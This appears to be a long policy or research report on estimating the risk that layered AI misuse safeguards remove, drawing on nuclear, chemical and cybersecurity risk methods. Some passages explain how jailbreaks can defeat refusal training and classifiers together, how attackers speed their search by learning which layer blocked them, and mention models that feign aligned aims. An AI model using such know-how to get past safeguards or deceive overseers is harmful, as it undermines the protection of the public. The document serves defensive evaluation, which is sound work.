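Suppose a model without safeguards poses 100 units of risk. A classifier alone leaves 20 units, monitoring alone leaves 40, and the two together leave 15. If their failures were unrelated, monitoring would miss 40% of the 20 units that get past the classifier, and only 8 would remain. Instead it misses 15 of the 20, or 75%, perhaps because people who can beat a classifier are also better at avoiding notice.

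If each unit is one attacker and neither safeguard changes how the other works, these totals determine how many attackers each safeguard would stop on its own.

| | Monitoring would stop | Monitoring would miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier would stop | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Classifier would miss | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Either safeguard would stop the 55 attackers in the first cell, so the credit for them depends on which one the developer installs first.

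| | Risk removed if added first | Risk removed if added last | Average of the two (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 80 | 25 | 52.5 |
| Monitoring | 60 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Sum | 140 | 30 | 85 |

Only the last column, the average, adds up to the 85 units that the two safeguards remove together. The first column counts the 55 shared attackers twice, the second leaves them out, and the average assigns half of them to each safeguard.

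The added-last figure is the right one for deciding whether to add or keep a safeguard, because it is the marginal risk reduction. A developer with a working classifier should therefore value monitoring at 5 units, regardless of how much risk monitoring would remove alone.

The added-first figure suits a developer that has no safeguards yet and can build only one. It also applies when the other safeguards fail. Suppose a published jailbreak disables the classifier for a tenth of the year. Monitoring then removes 5 units of risk for nine tenths of the year and 60 for the rest, or 10.5 on average. A developer that measures monitoring only while the classifier works would therefore underestimate its average risk reduction by about half.

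The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, extends the average to any number of safeguards. For safeguard *i* among *n* safeguards, it is

(1 / *n*!) × Σ [v(S + *i*) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all *n*! orders in which the developer could have installed the safeguards. S is the set installed before *i* in a given order, and v(S) is the risk that this set removes. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit between teams or to split a joint bill, and here the classifier's share would be 62% and monitoring's 38%. It is a poor guide to which safeguard to cut, because dropping monitoring would add 5 units of risk, not the 32.5 units that the Shapley value assigns to it.

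### How every safeguard can look dispensable

Now suppose the developer adds a second classifier that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first.

| | Added first | Added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80 | 0 | 30.8 |
| Classifier B | 80 | 0 | 30.8 |
| Monitoring | 60 | 5 | 23.3 |

A cost review that considers one safeguard at a time would show that dropping either classifier A or classifier B alone does not increase risk. If the developer then drops both, the remaining risk rises from 15 units to 40. If it also drops monitoring because it decides that a 5-unit reduction is too small to justify it, the risk returns to 100.

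The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US nuclear regulator, pointed out in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that a single component may matter little to risk even though the group it belongs to matters. A developer can avoid cutting an important group of AI safeguards one at a time by re-estimating, after every cut, how much risk each remaining safeguard removes, and by also estimating how much risk groups of safeguards that do similar work remove together.

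The table also shows a weakness of Shapley values. Adding the second classifier lowers monitoring's share from 32.5 to 23.3, although monitoring stops the same people as before, and raises the classifiers' combined share from 52.5 to 61.7. A team could therefore claim more credit by listing one safeguard as two. All three methods put the classifier 20 units ahead of monitoring with only two safeguards, but with three, monitoring ranks highest by the added-last method and lowest by the other two.

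Some safeguards remove more risk together than the sum of what each removes alone, which reverses the errors. In the earlier example of replacement accounts, identity checks and bans each removed no risk alone, but together they removed 60%. Each is worth 0 points when added first and 60 when added last, and the Shapley value gives each 30. The added-first method undervalues both safeguards, and a developer that tried them one at a time would build neither.

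The same applies to two companies when blocked attackers can switch between their models, so a regulator has to value the companies' safeguards as a pair.

### Trees and importance measures

Engineers use diagrams to analyze such combinations. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of reactor safety.

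An event tree for the example starts with 100 attackers, of whom the classifier stops 80. Monitoring misses 75% of those who beat the classifier, so 15 of the remaining 20 get past both safeguards. An analyst who used monitoring's overall miss rate of 40% would wrongly estimate that 8 do.

A fault tree helps find routes that avoid the safeguards. Suppose 5 of the 15 remaining units come from attackers who use a stolen copy of the model, which neither the classifier nor monitoring covers. The other 10 require both safeguards to fail. Reactor analysts would then calculate several importance measures for each safeguard. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined two of them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Risk achievement worth is how much risk rises if a feature fails completely, and risk reduction worth is how much it falls if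 the feature becomes perfect. A third, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of present risk that involves the feature's failure.

| | Classifier | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | 40 ÷ 15 = 2.7 | 20 ÷ 15 = 1.3 |
| Risk reduction worth | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 10 ÷ 15 = 67% | 10 ÷ 15 = 67% |

An NRC glossary allows analysts to express risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth as differences instead of ratios. As a difference, risk achievement worth is 25 units for the classifier and 5 for monitoring, the same as the added-last figures. Vesely and colleagues recommend this measure for deciding which features most need maintenance, which puts the classifier first. They recommend risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve. The two safeguards tie on that measure because perfecting either would block the only route that runs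 through them, so the developer should improve whichever is cheaper to improve.

Reactor engineers' cut-offs don't transfer to AI. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cites an application that rates a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1. This threshold can sort the many components of a power station, but both safeguards in the example far exceed it. The committee calls the choice of measure somewhat arbitrary and warns that an incomplete risk model distorts the results. For example, if the analyst left out the stolen copy, a perfect classifier would appear to remove all the risk. The committee prefers to calculate how each option changes total risk, and uses importance measures where that is hard. An AI developer with four or five safeguards can usually do the direct calculation if it has measured the combinations.

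### Credit for layers that are not independent

The chemical industry has a stricter approach, called layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often a dangerous fault occurs and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails when needed. If a fault happens once in 10 years, the alarm fails one time in 10, and the relief valve fails one time in 100, the accident happens about once in 10,000 years. *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* describes the result as an order-of-magnitude approximation, valid only if the analyst follows the rules about what counts as a layer.

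The most important rule is independence, which means a layer earns no credit if it shares a cause of failure with another layer or with the original fault. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) also lists functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change as core attributes of a layer. For a classifier, management of change could mean retesting it whenever the developer retrains the model behind it.

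In the two-safeguard example, an analyst following the rule would credit only the classifier and estimate a remaining risk of 20 units. Assuming independence gives 8, and the true figure is 15. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* describes this problem in chemical plants, where assuming independence can be too optimistic and ignoring a partly dependent layer is pessimistic. Ignoring the layer is cautious when the developer is judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but not when the developer is deciding whether to keep monitoring, because it treats monitoring as removing no risk.

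The rule is especially hard to satisfy when the danger comes from a person, because an attacker, unlike a leaking valve, can wait until a safeguard is weak. Applied strictly, the rule might leave nearly every AI safeguard without credit.

Nuclear analysts estimate the dependence instead of forbidding it. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. If a component fails with probability Q, the analyst assumes that a share β of those failures comes from causes that disable every similar component at once. For *n* identical layers,

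chance that all fail ≈ [(1 − β) × Q]ⁿ + β × Q.

The table applies this to layers that each fail 10% of the time.

| Number of layers | β = 0 | β = 10% | β = 50% | β = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the two extremes of the bottom row to explain why defence in depth depends on whether safeguards fail together. The middle columns show that even a modest β soon limits how far additional layers can reduce the risk. With three layers and a β of 10%, adding a fourth layer lowers the chance of total failure only from 1.07% to 1.01%, whereas halving β instead lowers it to 0.59%. After two or three layers, a developer gains more by making the layers different from one another than by adding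 more of them.

In the two-safeguard example, a similar calculation implies that about two thirds of the classifier's failures come from causes that also defeat monitoring.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, so it can't represent a jailbreak that beats two filters out of three. The NRC's reactor models use alpha factors, which are the shares of failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. A developer could calculate these from red-team records. If 100 jailbreaks beat at least one of three filters, with 60 beating exactly one, 25 beating two and 15 beating all three, the alpha factors are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The developer would also have to record attempts that at least one filter stopped, since bounty hunters mostly report jailbreaks that beat everything. An NRC handbook still recommends the beta factor where data on shared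 failures are scarce, as they probably are for most AI safeguards.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor to software in digital control systems. Unlike two pumps of the same design, which wear at slightly different rates, two copies of a program make the same mistake on the same input. The paper attributes a common-cause failure to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, the link through which the cause reaches several components. A developer can look for both in its own safeguards.

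### Why AI safeguards fail together, or don't

Shared training data are one such link. If a developer trains a model's refusals and its classifier on examples drawn from the same list of dangerous topics, a threat missing from the list gets past both. Using one family of models as both assistant and judge is cheap, but it creates another link, because a request that looks innocent to the assistant may also look innocent to the judge.

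Layers can also share ordinary equipment. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes chemical plants whose "almost" independent layers depend on the same electricity or cooling water. In an AI service, one faulty update might switch off two classifiers at once.

The attacker may be the strongest source of dependence between safeguards, since one person can study the whole system. Suppose 1 in 100 tricks gets past a model's refusal training, a different 1 in 100 gets past the classifier, and an attack needs one of each. An attacker who sees only that an attempt failed must find both at once, which takes about 10,000 tries. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked the attempt can find them separately, in about 200. The layers' failure rates are unrelated in both cases, but this information reduces the attacker's effort from the product of the two searches to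 their sum. A developer can make the search harder by not revealing which safeguard blocked a request.

There are also good reasons to expect some safeguards to stop attacks that others miss. A classifier reads one exchange, monitoring can use weeks of account history, and an identity check may not look at the conversation at all. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier doesn't give the attacker a verified account. Some attackers may even become easier to catch while developing a jailbreak, because hundreds of failed attempts leave a record. If enough attackers are caught this way, the two safeguards could leave fewer than the 8 units that independence predicts.

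A judge can help even if it comes from the same model family as the model it checks. In tests by Mariaccia and colleagues, models answered some prompts that they had classified as harmful, so the same model made different mistakes in the two roles.

There is little direct evidence on correlated failure. Every universal jailbreak that AISI has found in a system with both refusal training and classifiers shows that the two can fail together, but not how often one fails when the other does. Measuring that requires testing each layer on the same attacks.

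Dung and Mai reasoned about which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven methods for preventing a model from causing harm on its own. The conditions included a sudden jump in a model's abilities and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They concluded that the cheapest methods have nearly the same weaknesses. Two of these methods train a model towards its better-rated answers, one using ratings from people and the other using ratings from an AI. All five conditions that could defeat the human-rated method could also defeat the AI-rated one.

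Other pairs of safeguards have fewer failure conditions in common. In AI debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust signals inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Only one of the seven conditions could defeat both safeguards, which is that the model carries its training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

The paper is weak evidence about beta factors for misuse safeguards. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, leave out monitoring, and focus on misaligned models rather than human attackers. Counting shared conditions also doesn't account for how likely each one is. Two methods that share one very likely weakness may fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones.

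Their practical advice probably does carry over. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a method that fails differently from the others, even if it is less reliable. Suppose a developer has a classifier that leaves 20 units of risk and can add one more safeguard. A second classifier would leave 15 units on its own but shares most of the first one's blind spots, so together they leave 12. An identity check would leave 50 on its own but fails for unrelated reasons, so together they leave 10. The identity check is much worse alone, but adding it removes 10 units, while adding the second classifier removes 8.

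### Testing the combinations

A developer can measure these interactions with a factorial test, which covers every combination of safeguards switched on and off. Two safeguards require four versions of the system, three require eight, and ten require 1,024. The four results in the running example (100, 20, 40 and 15) are enough to calculate every figure in the first two tables.

Testing every combination of safeguards with human testers is expensive. Anthropic's private bounty tested one version, and testing eight at the same scale would take about 38,000 hours and $760,000 in bounties, before staff costs. With five safeguards, the developer can test a carefully chosen 16 of the 32 versions and still estimate each safeguard's own effect and the interaction of every pair, assuming that interactions among three or more are negligible.

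A developer also needs about 220 separate attacks on each of the three guarded versions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 15 units from the 8 that independence predicts. If each safeguard missed a tenth as much (2% and 4%) and the joint miss rate was 0.15% instead of the expected 0.08%, each version would need about 15,000. Interactions are therefore hardest to measure for the strongest safeguards. A developer can automate that many attacks on a classifier, but testing monitoring requires people to act out projects over weeks. Even the easier case would take 660 attacks in total, 11 times the 60 planted accounts suggested for measuring monitoring alone.

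A developer can measure all the overlaps among safeguards with a single set of attacks by leaving every safeguard running, letting none of them block anything, and recording which ones would have stopped each attack. This works for a fixed list of attacks but not for attackers who adapt, because someone who is never refused has no reason to look for a way around a refusal. The developer must also decide what "monitoring alone" means, because if monitoring relies on the classifier's flags, switching the classifier off also weakens monitoring.

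The safety case that Clymer and colleagues propose avoids some of this work by having a separate team test bans and adding the resulting delay to the main red team's results. This accounts for one interaction, since the classifiers help determine how often a ban would occur. It misses any single cause that would remove both delays, such as a reseller that supplies fresh accounts with a working jailbreak, even if each team measured its own delay correctly.

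Where testing is impossible, an analyst can ask experts about each combination. To divide the credit for the biorisk package, for example, the survey would have needed two more forecasts, one with only the protection against jailbreaks and one with only the DNA screening. The number of questions grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues count 10 pairwise correlations in a risk model with five inputs and 45 in a model with ten. They find that most current models assume independence, which they call "rarely justified". But they warn that modelling every dependence can add more uncertainty than it removes.

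One suggested check is whether Shapley values rank a model's inputs in the same order when different experts supply the numbers. An analyst could do the same for safeguards. A stable order would show that the ranking doesn't depend on whose numbers the analyst used, but all the experts might still be overlooking a weakness that the safeguards share.

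## What information security learned from measuring its own controls

Information security, the protection of computers and data from intruders, is the best available test of whether anyone can estimate how much a single safeguard helps against human attackers. Its specialists have long dealt with opponents who adapt and with overlapping layers of safeguards, which they call "controls". Since the 1970s, some have tried to express the benefit of each control in money.

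### Annual loss expectancy

In 1978 the US government began requiring its agencies to analyse the risks to their computer systems. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) gave them a method, which multiplies two estimates:

annual loss expectancy (ALE) = loss per event × events per year.

The Bureau knew that neither number would be exact, so it asked analysts only for the nearest factor of ten. One of its examples is a payment system in which anyone who knows of a certain weakness can change a recipient's address and collect the cheques. If such a theft has never happened, the Bureau recommends using common sense to estimate how often it would. The analyst should assume one theft every three years if one or two hundred people know about the weakness, and one every 100 days if nearly a thousand do. If each theft would cost $10,000,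 the ALE with the Bureau's rounding is about $3,300 in the first case and $33,000 in the second.

To decide whether a control is worth buying, analysts often calculate the return on security investment (ROSI):

ROSI = (ALE × share of loss prevented − cost of control) ÷ cost of control.

A control that costs $5,000 a year and prevents half the thefts has a return of 233% if the ALE is $33,000, and −67% if it is $3,300. The decision depends on how many employees know a trick, and on the figure of one half, which I have assumed. The Bureau told analysts to ignore existing controls at first and to judge their effectiveness in a later step. Rounding an estimate to the nearest power of ten can put it off by a factor of about 3, so the product of two such estimates can be off by a factor of 10 even when the judgements behind them are right.

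Better data on how well security controls work proved hard to get. Systems and attackers changed before anyone could build up a long record, many victims didn't disclose incidents, and few studies measured what a control had prevented. An Oxford study, *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, concludes that nobody can verifiably measure the value of complying with security standards. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* reports that policymakers still can't compare interventions by how much harm they prevent.

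### The 37% rule

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb took a more theoretical approach in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Their model has a firm that faces a breach with probability v and loss L, so its expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability to S(z), and each extra pound helps less than the one before. The firm chooses z to maximise

(v − S(z)) × L − z.

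For two broad families of curves, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one of those families, each extra pound removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so S(z) = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The best level of spending is then

z = ln(kvL) / k.

The firm's optimal spending, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. This share peaks at 1/e when x = e. A firm at that peak with an expected loss of £10 million would spend £3.7 million and cut its risk by 63%. The firm would spend less if its spending were less effective, because it would get little for its money, and also if its spending were more effective, because it would need less of it.

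The rule depends on smooth, diminishing returns. Suppose a firm can buy a control only as a whole, for £9 million, and it removes the entire expected loss of £10 million. The firm should buy it, even though that means spending 90% of the expected loss. The returns on AI safeguards can also jump. In the earlier example of attackers with limited patience, a delay of up to two weeks removed no risk and a slightly longer one removed 60%.

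The rule also assumes that a firm counts only its own losses and gives a pound of loss the same weight as a pound of spending. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of ten, the firm in the example would keep spending until an extra pound prevented only 10p of loss. It would spend about £12.2 million, more than the whole expected loss, and cut the risk by 96%. The 37% rule therefore does not limit spending for a developer whose model could harm the public. Even a firm that met all the conditions would need to know k, which requires estimating how much risk each control removes.

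### Ranges instead of single numbers

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) replaces the single figures in ALE with ranges. Jackson and colleagues consider it the most mature attempt to apply insurers' methods to cyber risk. An analyst estimates a range for how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a success costs. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each range, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times.

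Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of each of three ranges: a firm faces 2 to 20 attempts a year, 1% to 10% of attempts would succeed, and a success would cost £100,000 to £10 million. If the three estimates are independent and lognormally distributed (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the results are as follows.

| | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Low end (5th percentile) | £12,000 |
| Median | £200,000 |
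| Average | £870,000 |
| High end (95th percentile) | £3.4 million |

This is better than a single ALE because it shows a manager that the estimate is uncertain by a factor of nearly 300. But the simulation adds no information about the controls. If a control halves an attack's chance of success, every figure in the table halves, but the analyst still has to get that reduction from another source. Jackson and colleagues add that FAIR suits human threats that change slowly, but can't represent AI abilities that improve quickly or show which ability makes which attack possible.

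Researchers have rarely checked methods for measuring security against real losses. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 and concluded that the validity of most methods was still unclear, because hardly anyone had compared them with operational data. Many of their assumptions came from other fields, such as reliability engineering, with little evidence that they held for security. In 2021, Woods and Böhme systematically reviewed empirical studies to find out which interventions effectively reduce harm. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), the answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". The 2024 review made more progress by adding reports from insurers and security companies, which can see incidents that never become public. Of its 18 studies, the most informative for AI concern two popular controls,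 a second login step and training against fraudulent emails.

### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) makes users prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code sent to their phone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts at Microsoft, their employer. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and counted those that intruders had broken into. The specialists could review only a fraction of cases, so the team used a random sample of accounts to estimate what share of all break-ins the reviews had captured, then divided the count by that share. They borrowed this technique from epidemiologists, who use it to study behaviour people underreport.

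| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins confirmed by review | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of break-ins captured | 2.2% to 3.0% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
| Estimated total break-ins | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts broken into | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The bottom row implies that MFA cuts the risk by 99.22%, but much of that reduction comes from the second row. The figures imply 700 to 750 million accounts in each group, so if the reviews had captured the same share of break-ins in both, the reduction would have been about 91%, leaving 9% of the risk instead of 0.8%. Meyer and colleagues don't explain why the reviews captured a much larger share in one group.

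Meyer and colleagues' second test is more convincing. Among accounts whose passwords had leaked, they found 7,861 with MFA that attackers had tried to enter using the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attempts. Every account faced an attacker with the right password, so the result doesn't depend on whether accounts with MFA attract fewer attackers in general. But an average doesn't show differences between attackers. They cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which login challenges stopped every automated attack but only 76% of targeted ones.

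The insurance broker Marsh asked organisations which of eleven controls they used, compared the answers with their cyber insurance claims, and reached a far less impressive figure. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives the ratios for several controls, and the percentages can be calculated from them.

| Control | How many times less likely a claim was | Reduction in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down unneeded features) | 5.58 | 82% |
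| Restricting administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| MFA | 1.44 | 31% |

Of the eleven controls, MFA had the weakest association with claims. This may be partly because an intruder needs only one way in. The next table applies Microsoft's rates to organisations of different sizes, assuming that break-ins are independent. In the last column, the organisation has missed one account in 20.

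| Accounts in the organisation | Chance of at least one break-in without MFA | With MFA on every account | With MFA on 95% of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 8% | 44% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 55% | nearly 100% |

For the largest organisation, a control that removes 99% of the risk per account removes almost none of the risk of a break-in if 5% of accounts lack it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests uneven rollout as one explanation for Marsh's result. Another is that Marsh's clients may be large organisations that face more capable attackers. An AI developer could also have uneven protection if it put a strong classifier on its main chatbot but a weak one on an older model or a partner's channel. The strong classifier would do very well in tests, but attackers would use the less protected route.

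### Well-run organisations suffer less anyway

Marsh's figures have a more general weakness, selection bias. Organisations choose their own controls, and those that choose well also tend to do other things well. Simply comparing organisations therefore attributes the effect of good management to the control.

Suppose half of all firms are well run and have a 1% yearly chance of an incident, while the other half are badly run and have a 4% chance. If 80% of the well-run firms and 20% of the badly run ones adopt a control that does nothing, its users will have an average risk of 1.6% and other firms will have 3.4%. The control will appear to make incidents about 2.1 times less likely, a better result than Marsh found for training, email filtering or MFA.

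*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study by the firms Arete and Cyentia that provides some direct evidence of this selection effect. Companies with MFA paid ransoms in 69% of ransomware incidents, compared with 81% for companies without it. MFA has no obvious effect on whether a company can recover once criminals have locked its files, so companies with MFA are probably better prepared in other ways, such as planning for recovery. An analyst can check any control this way. If the control seems to improve an outcome it could not plausibly affect, some of its apparent benefit elsewhere probably comes from selection too.

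Selection can also make good controls look harmful. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), show that in simple statistics, firms that spend more on security or install more updates have higher rates of compromise. Larger and more attractive targets spend more because they face more attacks. Once the analyst accounts for threat and exposure, indicators of good security help explain which firms get hacked.

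Timing causes a similar problem, because many firms buy protection only after an attack. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* addresses this with a survey of Israeli firms and an instrumental variable, something that changes how many precautions a firm takes but doesn't otherwise affect its chance of an incident. The instrument comes from questions about a government cybersecurity directive. The method fails if firms that know about directives are also better run, which seems likely.

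Anyone who studies AI safeguards through usage records faces the same problem. A company that buys access to the most closely guarded version of a model probably has careful staff. Users who receive warnings have already done something suspicious, so they will probably make more suspicious requests than other users even if the warnings work.

### Randomised trials of phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson only to those who click. Ordinary records are therefore misleading about the lesson's effect, as records of warnings to AI users would be.

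Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a US university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email, and so saw a lesson about phishing, clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. After adjusting for past behaviour and stable differences between people, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Much of the raw 11-point gap therefore reflects which people clicked in the first place. The range is still wide, even with nearly 200,000 observations.

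A randomised trial avoids most of this difficulty. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran one at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight months in 2023. They sent more than 19,500 employees ten different imitation phishing emails and randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson after clicking, and the fifth saw only an error page.

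Training lowered the average failure rate by about 2 percentage points, or 1.7 according to heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no significant difference. More than half of the lessons ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed fewer than a quarter. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but Ho and colleagues warn that they may have been more careful to begin with, since the study randomised who received a lesson, not who finished it.

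The error-page group also shows why a fall in susceptibility over time is weak evidence that training works. Some of the emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others more than 30%, so an employer that sent easier-to-spot emails later in the year would see a large improvement without any training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months, along with swings caused by hiring and summer holidays. Random allocation reduced these influences in that study but didn't eliminate them. In the hospital trial, the benefit of training was much smaller than the difference between an easy email and a hard one. A developer that compares attack success rates from different years has the same problem unless it uses the same attacks each time.

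Marsh's clients with security training were 43% less likely to make a claim. Selection probably accounts for much of that difference, because training that barely changes who clicks is unlikely to prevent nearly half of all claims. The two studies do measure different outcomes, though, since many clicks never lead to a claim.

### Why good results don't transfer

Even a sound study may not predict how well a control will work elsewhere, partly because attackers choose their methods. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes an assessment of Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme of basic controls. Researchers picked 200 known software flaws at random, and 137 of them affected the four imaginary firms in the study. The controls fully or partly protected against 98.5% of those, or all but about two. Real attackers don't choose flaws at random, and only about 5% of known flaws are ever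 exploited. If attackers use those two, the scheme would protect much less than 98.5% suggests. An average success rate over randomly chosen jailbreaks can mislead in the same way. Attackers may also switch to another target, just as they can switch to another AI model.

Unreported incidents also distort the results. Meyer and colleagues point out that people who discover a break-in often change their password and tell nobody. A control that helps an organisation notice intrusions can increase the number of recorded incidents while reducing the real number. For example, if monitoring cuts intrusions from 100 to 50 but raises the share noticed from 30% to 70%, recorded incidents rise from 30 to 35.

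Losses vary enormously in size, so a study may include too few serious cases to learn much about them. If one incident in 100 causes most of the damage, a comparison with 200 incidents in each group will contain about two serious cases per group, far too few to show whether the control prevents them. Other fields have this problem too. Woods and Böhme found that cyber losses are "not exceptional", whether typical or extreme.

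A rule that requires a control is not evidence that the control works. The University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* notes that insurers and regulators often require annual training although there is little public evidence for it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. A regulator who records only that a developer "has a classifier" or "verifies identities" would learn little about the risk those safeguards remove.

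### What AI developers could borrow

Security researchers had plenty of incidents to study. Microsoft's estimate implies about seven million compromised business accounts in five months, and Ho and colleagues count 725 large data breaches reported to the US health department in 2023. But there have been almost no incidents of catastrophic AI misuse. A comparison of two equal groups needs about 65 events in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that a control halves the frequency of an event. In the earlier example, where the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, collecting 65 events would take more than 80,000 years.

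A developer could count **near misses** instead, meaning accounts that got past a safeguard and asked for dangerous help, whether or not anyone came to harm. If every near miss were equally likely to end in disaster, risk would fall by the same percentage as near misses. But suppose that 990 of 1,000 near misses come from curious people and 10 from determined attackers, and a safeguard stops 99% of the first group and 20% of the second. Near misses fall by 98%, but risk falls by 20% if only the determined attackers would do serious harm. A developer should therefore count near misses separately by type of attacker wherever its investigators can tell the types apart.

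Claims data could help measure AI-assisted cybercrime, which already has many victims and leads to insurance payouts. The data could show whether attacks become more frequent or cause larger losses after a capable model becomes widely available. They would seldom show which model an attacker used, so it would be hard to credit any one developer's safeguards with a change. There are no claims to analyse for engineered epidemics.

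**Randomised trials** are easier for AI developers than for most security teams, because developers can assign different treatments to millions of users. It would be wrong to remove safeguards against biological weapons help for some users, but a trial could compare two ways of handling people whose requests a classifier has already blocked. Half might get a warning, and half might have to verify their identity. If 10% of the warned group and 8% of the verification group later triggered the classifier again, about 3,200 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

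Such a trial would mainly measure how innocent people respond, because most of the flagged users would be innocent. A dangerous user who switched to another company's model would look like a success. Users might also share jailbreaks across the two groups, which would hide some of the difference between them. Still, the trial would produce a fair comparison of two safeguards, which the phishing studies show is hard to get from ordinary records.

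**Mandatory reporting** would make the other methods more useful. Many academic studies of breaches exist only because laws forced companies to disclose them, and *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a 2022 US law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure as a similar opportunity. Microsoft and Google both studied their own login protections, but independent data matter because a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its product doesn't work.

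To estimate what a safeguard does, researchers need to know how many accounts with and without it had no incident, as well as which accounts had one. Otherwise they can't calculate an incident rate for either group. AI developers already have those totals, so a reporting rule could require them alongside the incidents. The rule could also cover which jailbreaks turned up in real misuse. The US government keeps a similar catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which helps organisations decide what to fix first. With a catalogue of jailbreaks, testers could give more weight to the attacks that real offenders use.

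## Ranking safeguards by cost-effectiveness when the inputs are uncertain

Even with better records, a developer will have to choose between safeguards using rough estimates. The usual method is to divide the risk each safeguard removes by its cost, rank the safeguards in what health economists call a league table, and build them from the top until the budget is spent. The ranking can be right even when every figure in it is wrong, but a plausible change in one assumption can also reverse it.

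### When a bad estimate doesn't matter

If two safeguards act on the same threat, an unknown base risk scales both benefits equally and doesn't affect their ranking. Whether either safeguard is worth its cost still depends on the base risk. Suppose a model adds 100 units of risk by helping novices. A better classifier would cost £10 million a year and remove 50 units, and identity checks would cost £4 million a year and remove 10. The classifier removes 5 units per million pounds and the identity checks remove 2.5, however many deaths a unit represents. At £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of ten, a developer may have to spend up to £20 million a year to avoid one expected death. If the 100 units amount to half a death a year, it can refuse both safeguards. If they amount to one and a half deaths, it must adopt the classifier but can refuse the identity checks. Above two deaths,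 it must adopt both, provided that they don't stop the same people.

Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about whole risk models. Two models may estimate very different yearly damage but rank three interventions in the same order, and this agreement may matter more for a decision than accurate totals. They also think a developer may need one model for choosing safeguards, which has to trace how each safeguard interrupts an attack, and another for judging whether a risk is tolerable, which has to be cautious and precise near the limit. However, agreement is only reassuring if the models differ in the assumptions that matter, since models that all assume novice attackers would all rank the classifier first.

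### How the order flips

Classifiers and identity checks might perform quite differently against a few determined groups. These groups can often work out how to beat a classifier, but replacing verified accounts continues to take them time. Novices mostly register under their own names, so identity checks stop fewer of them.

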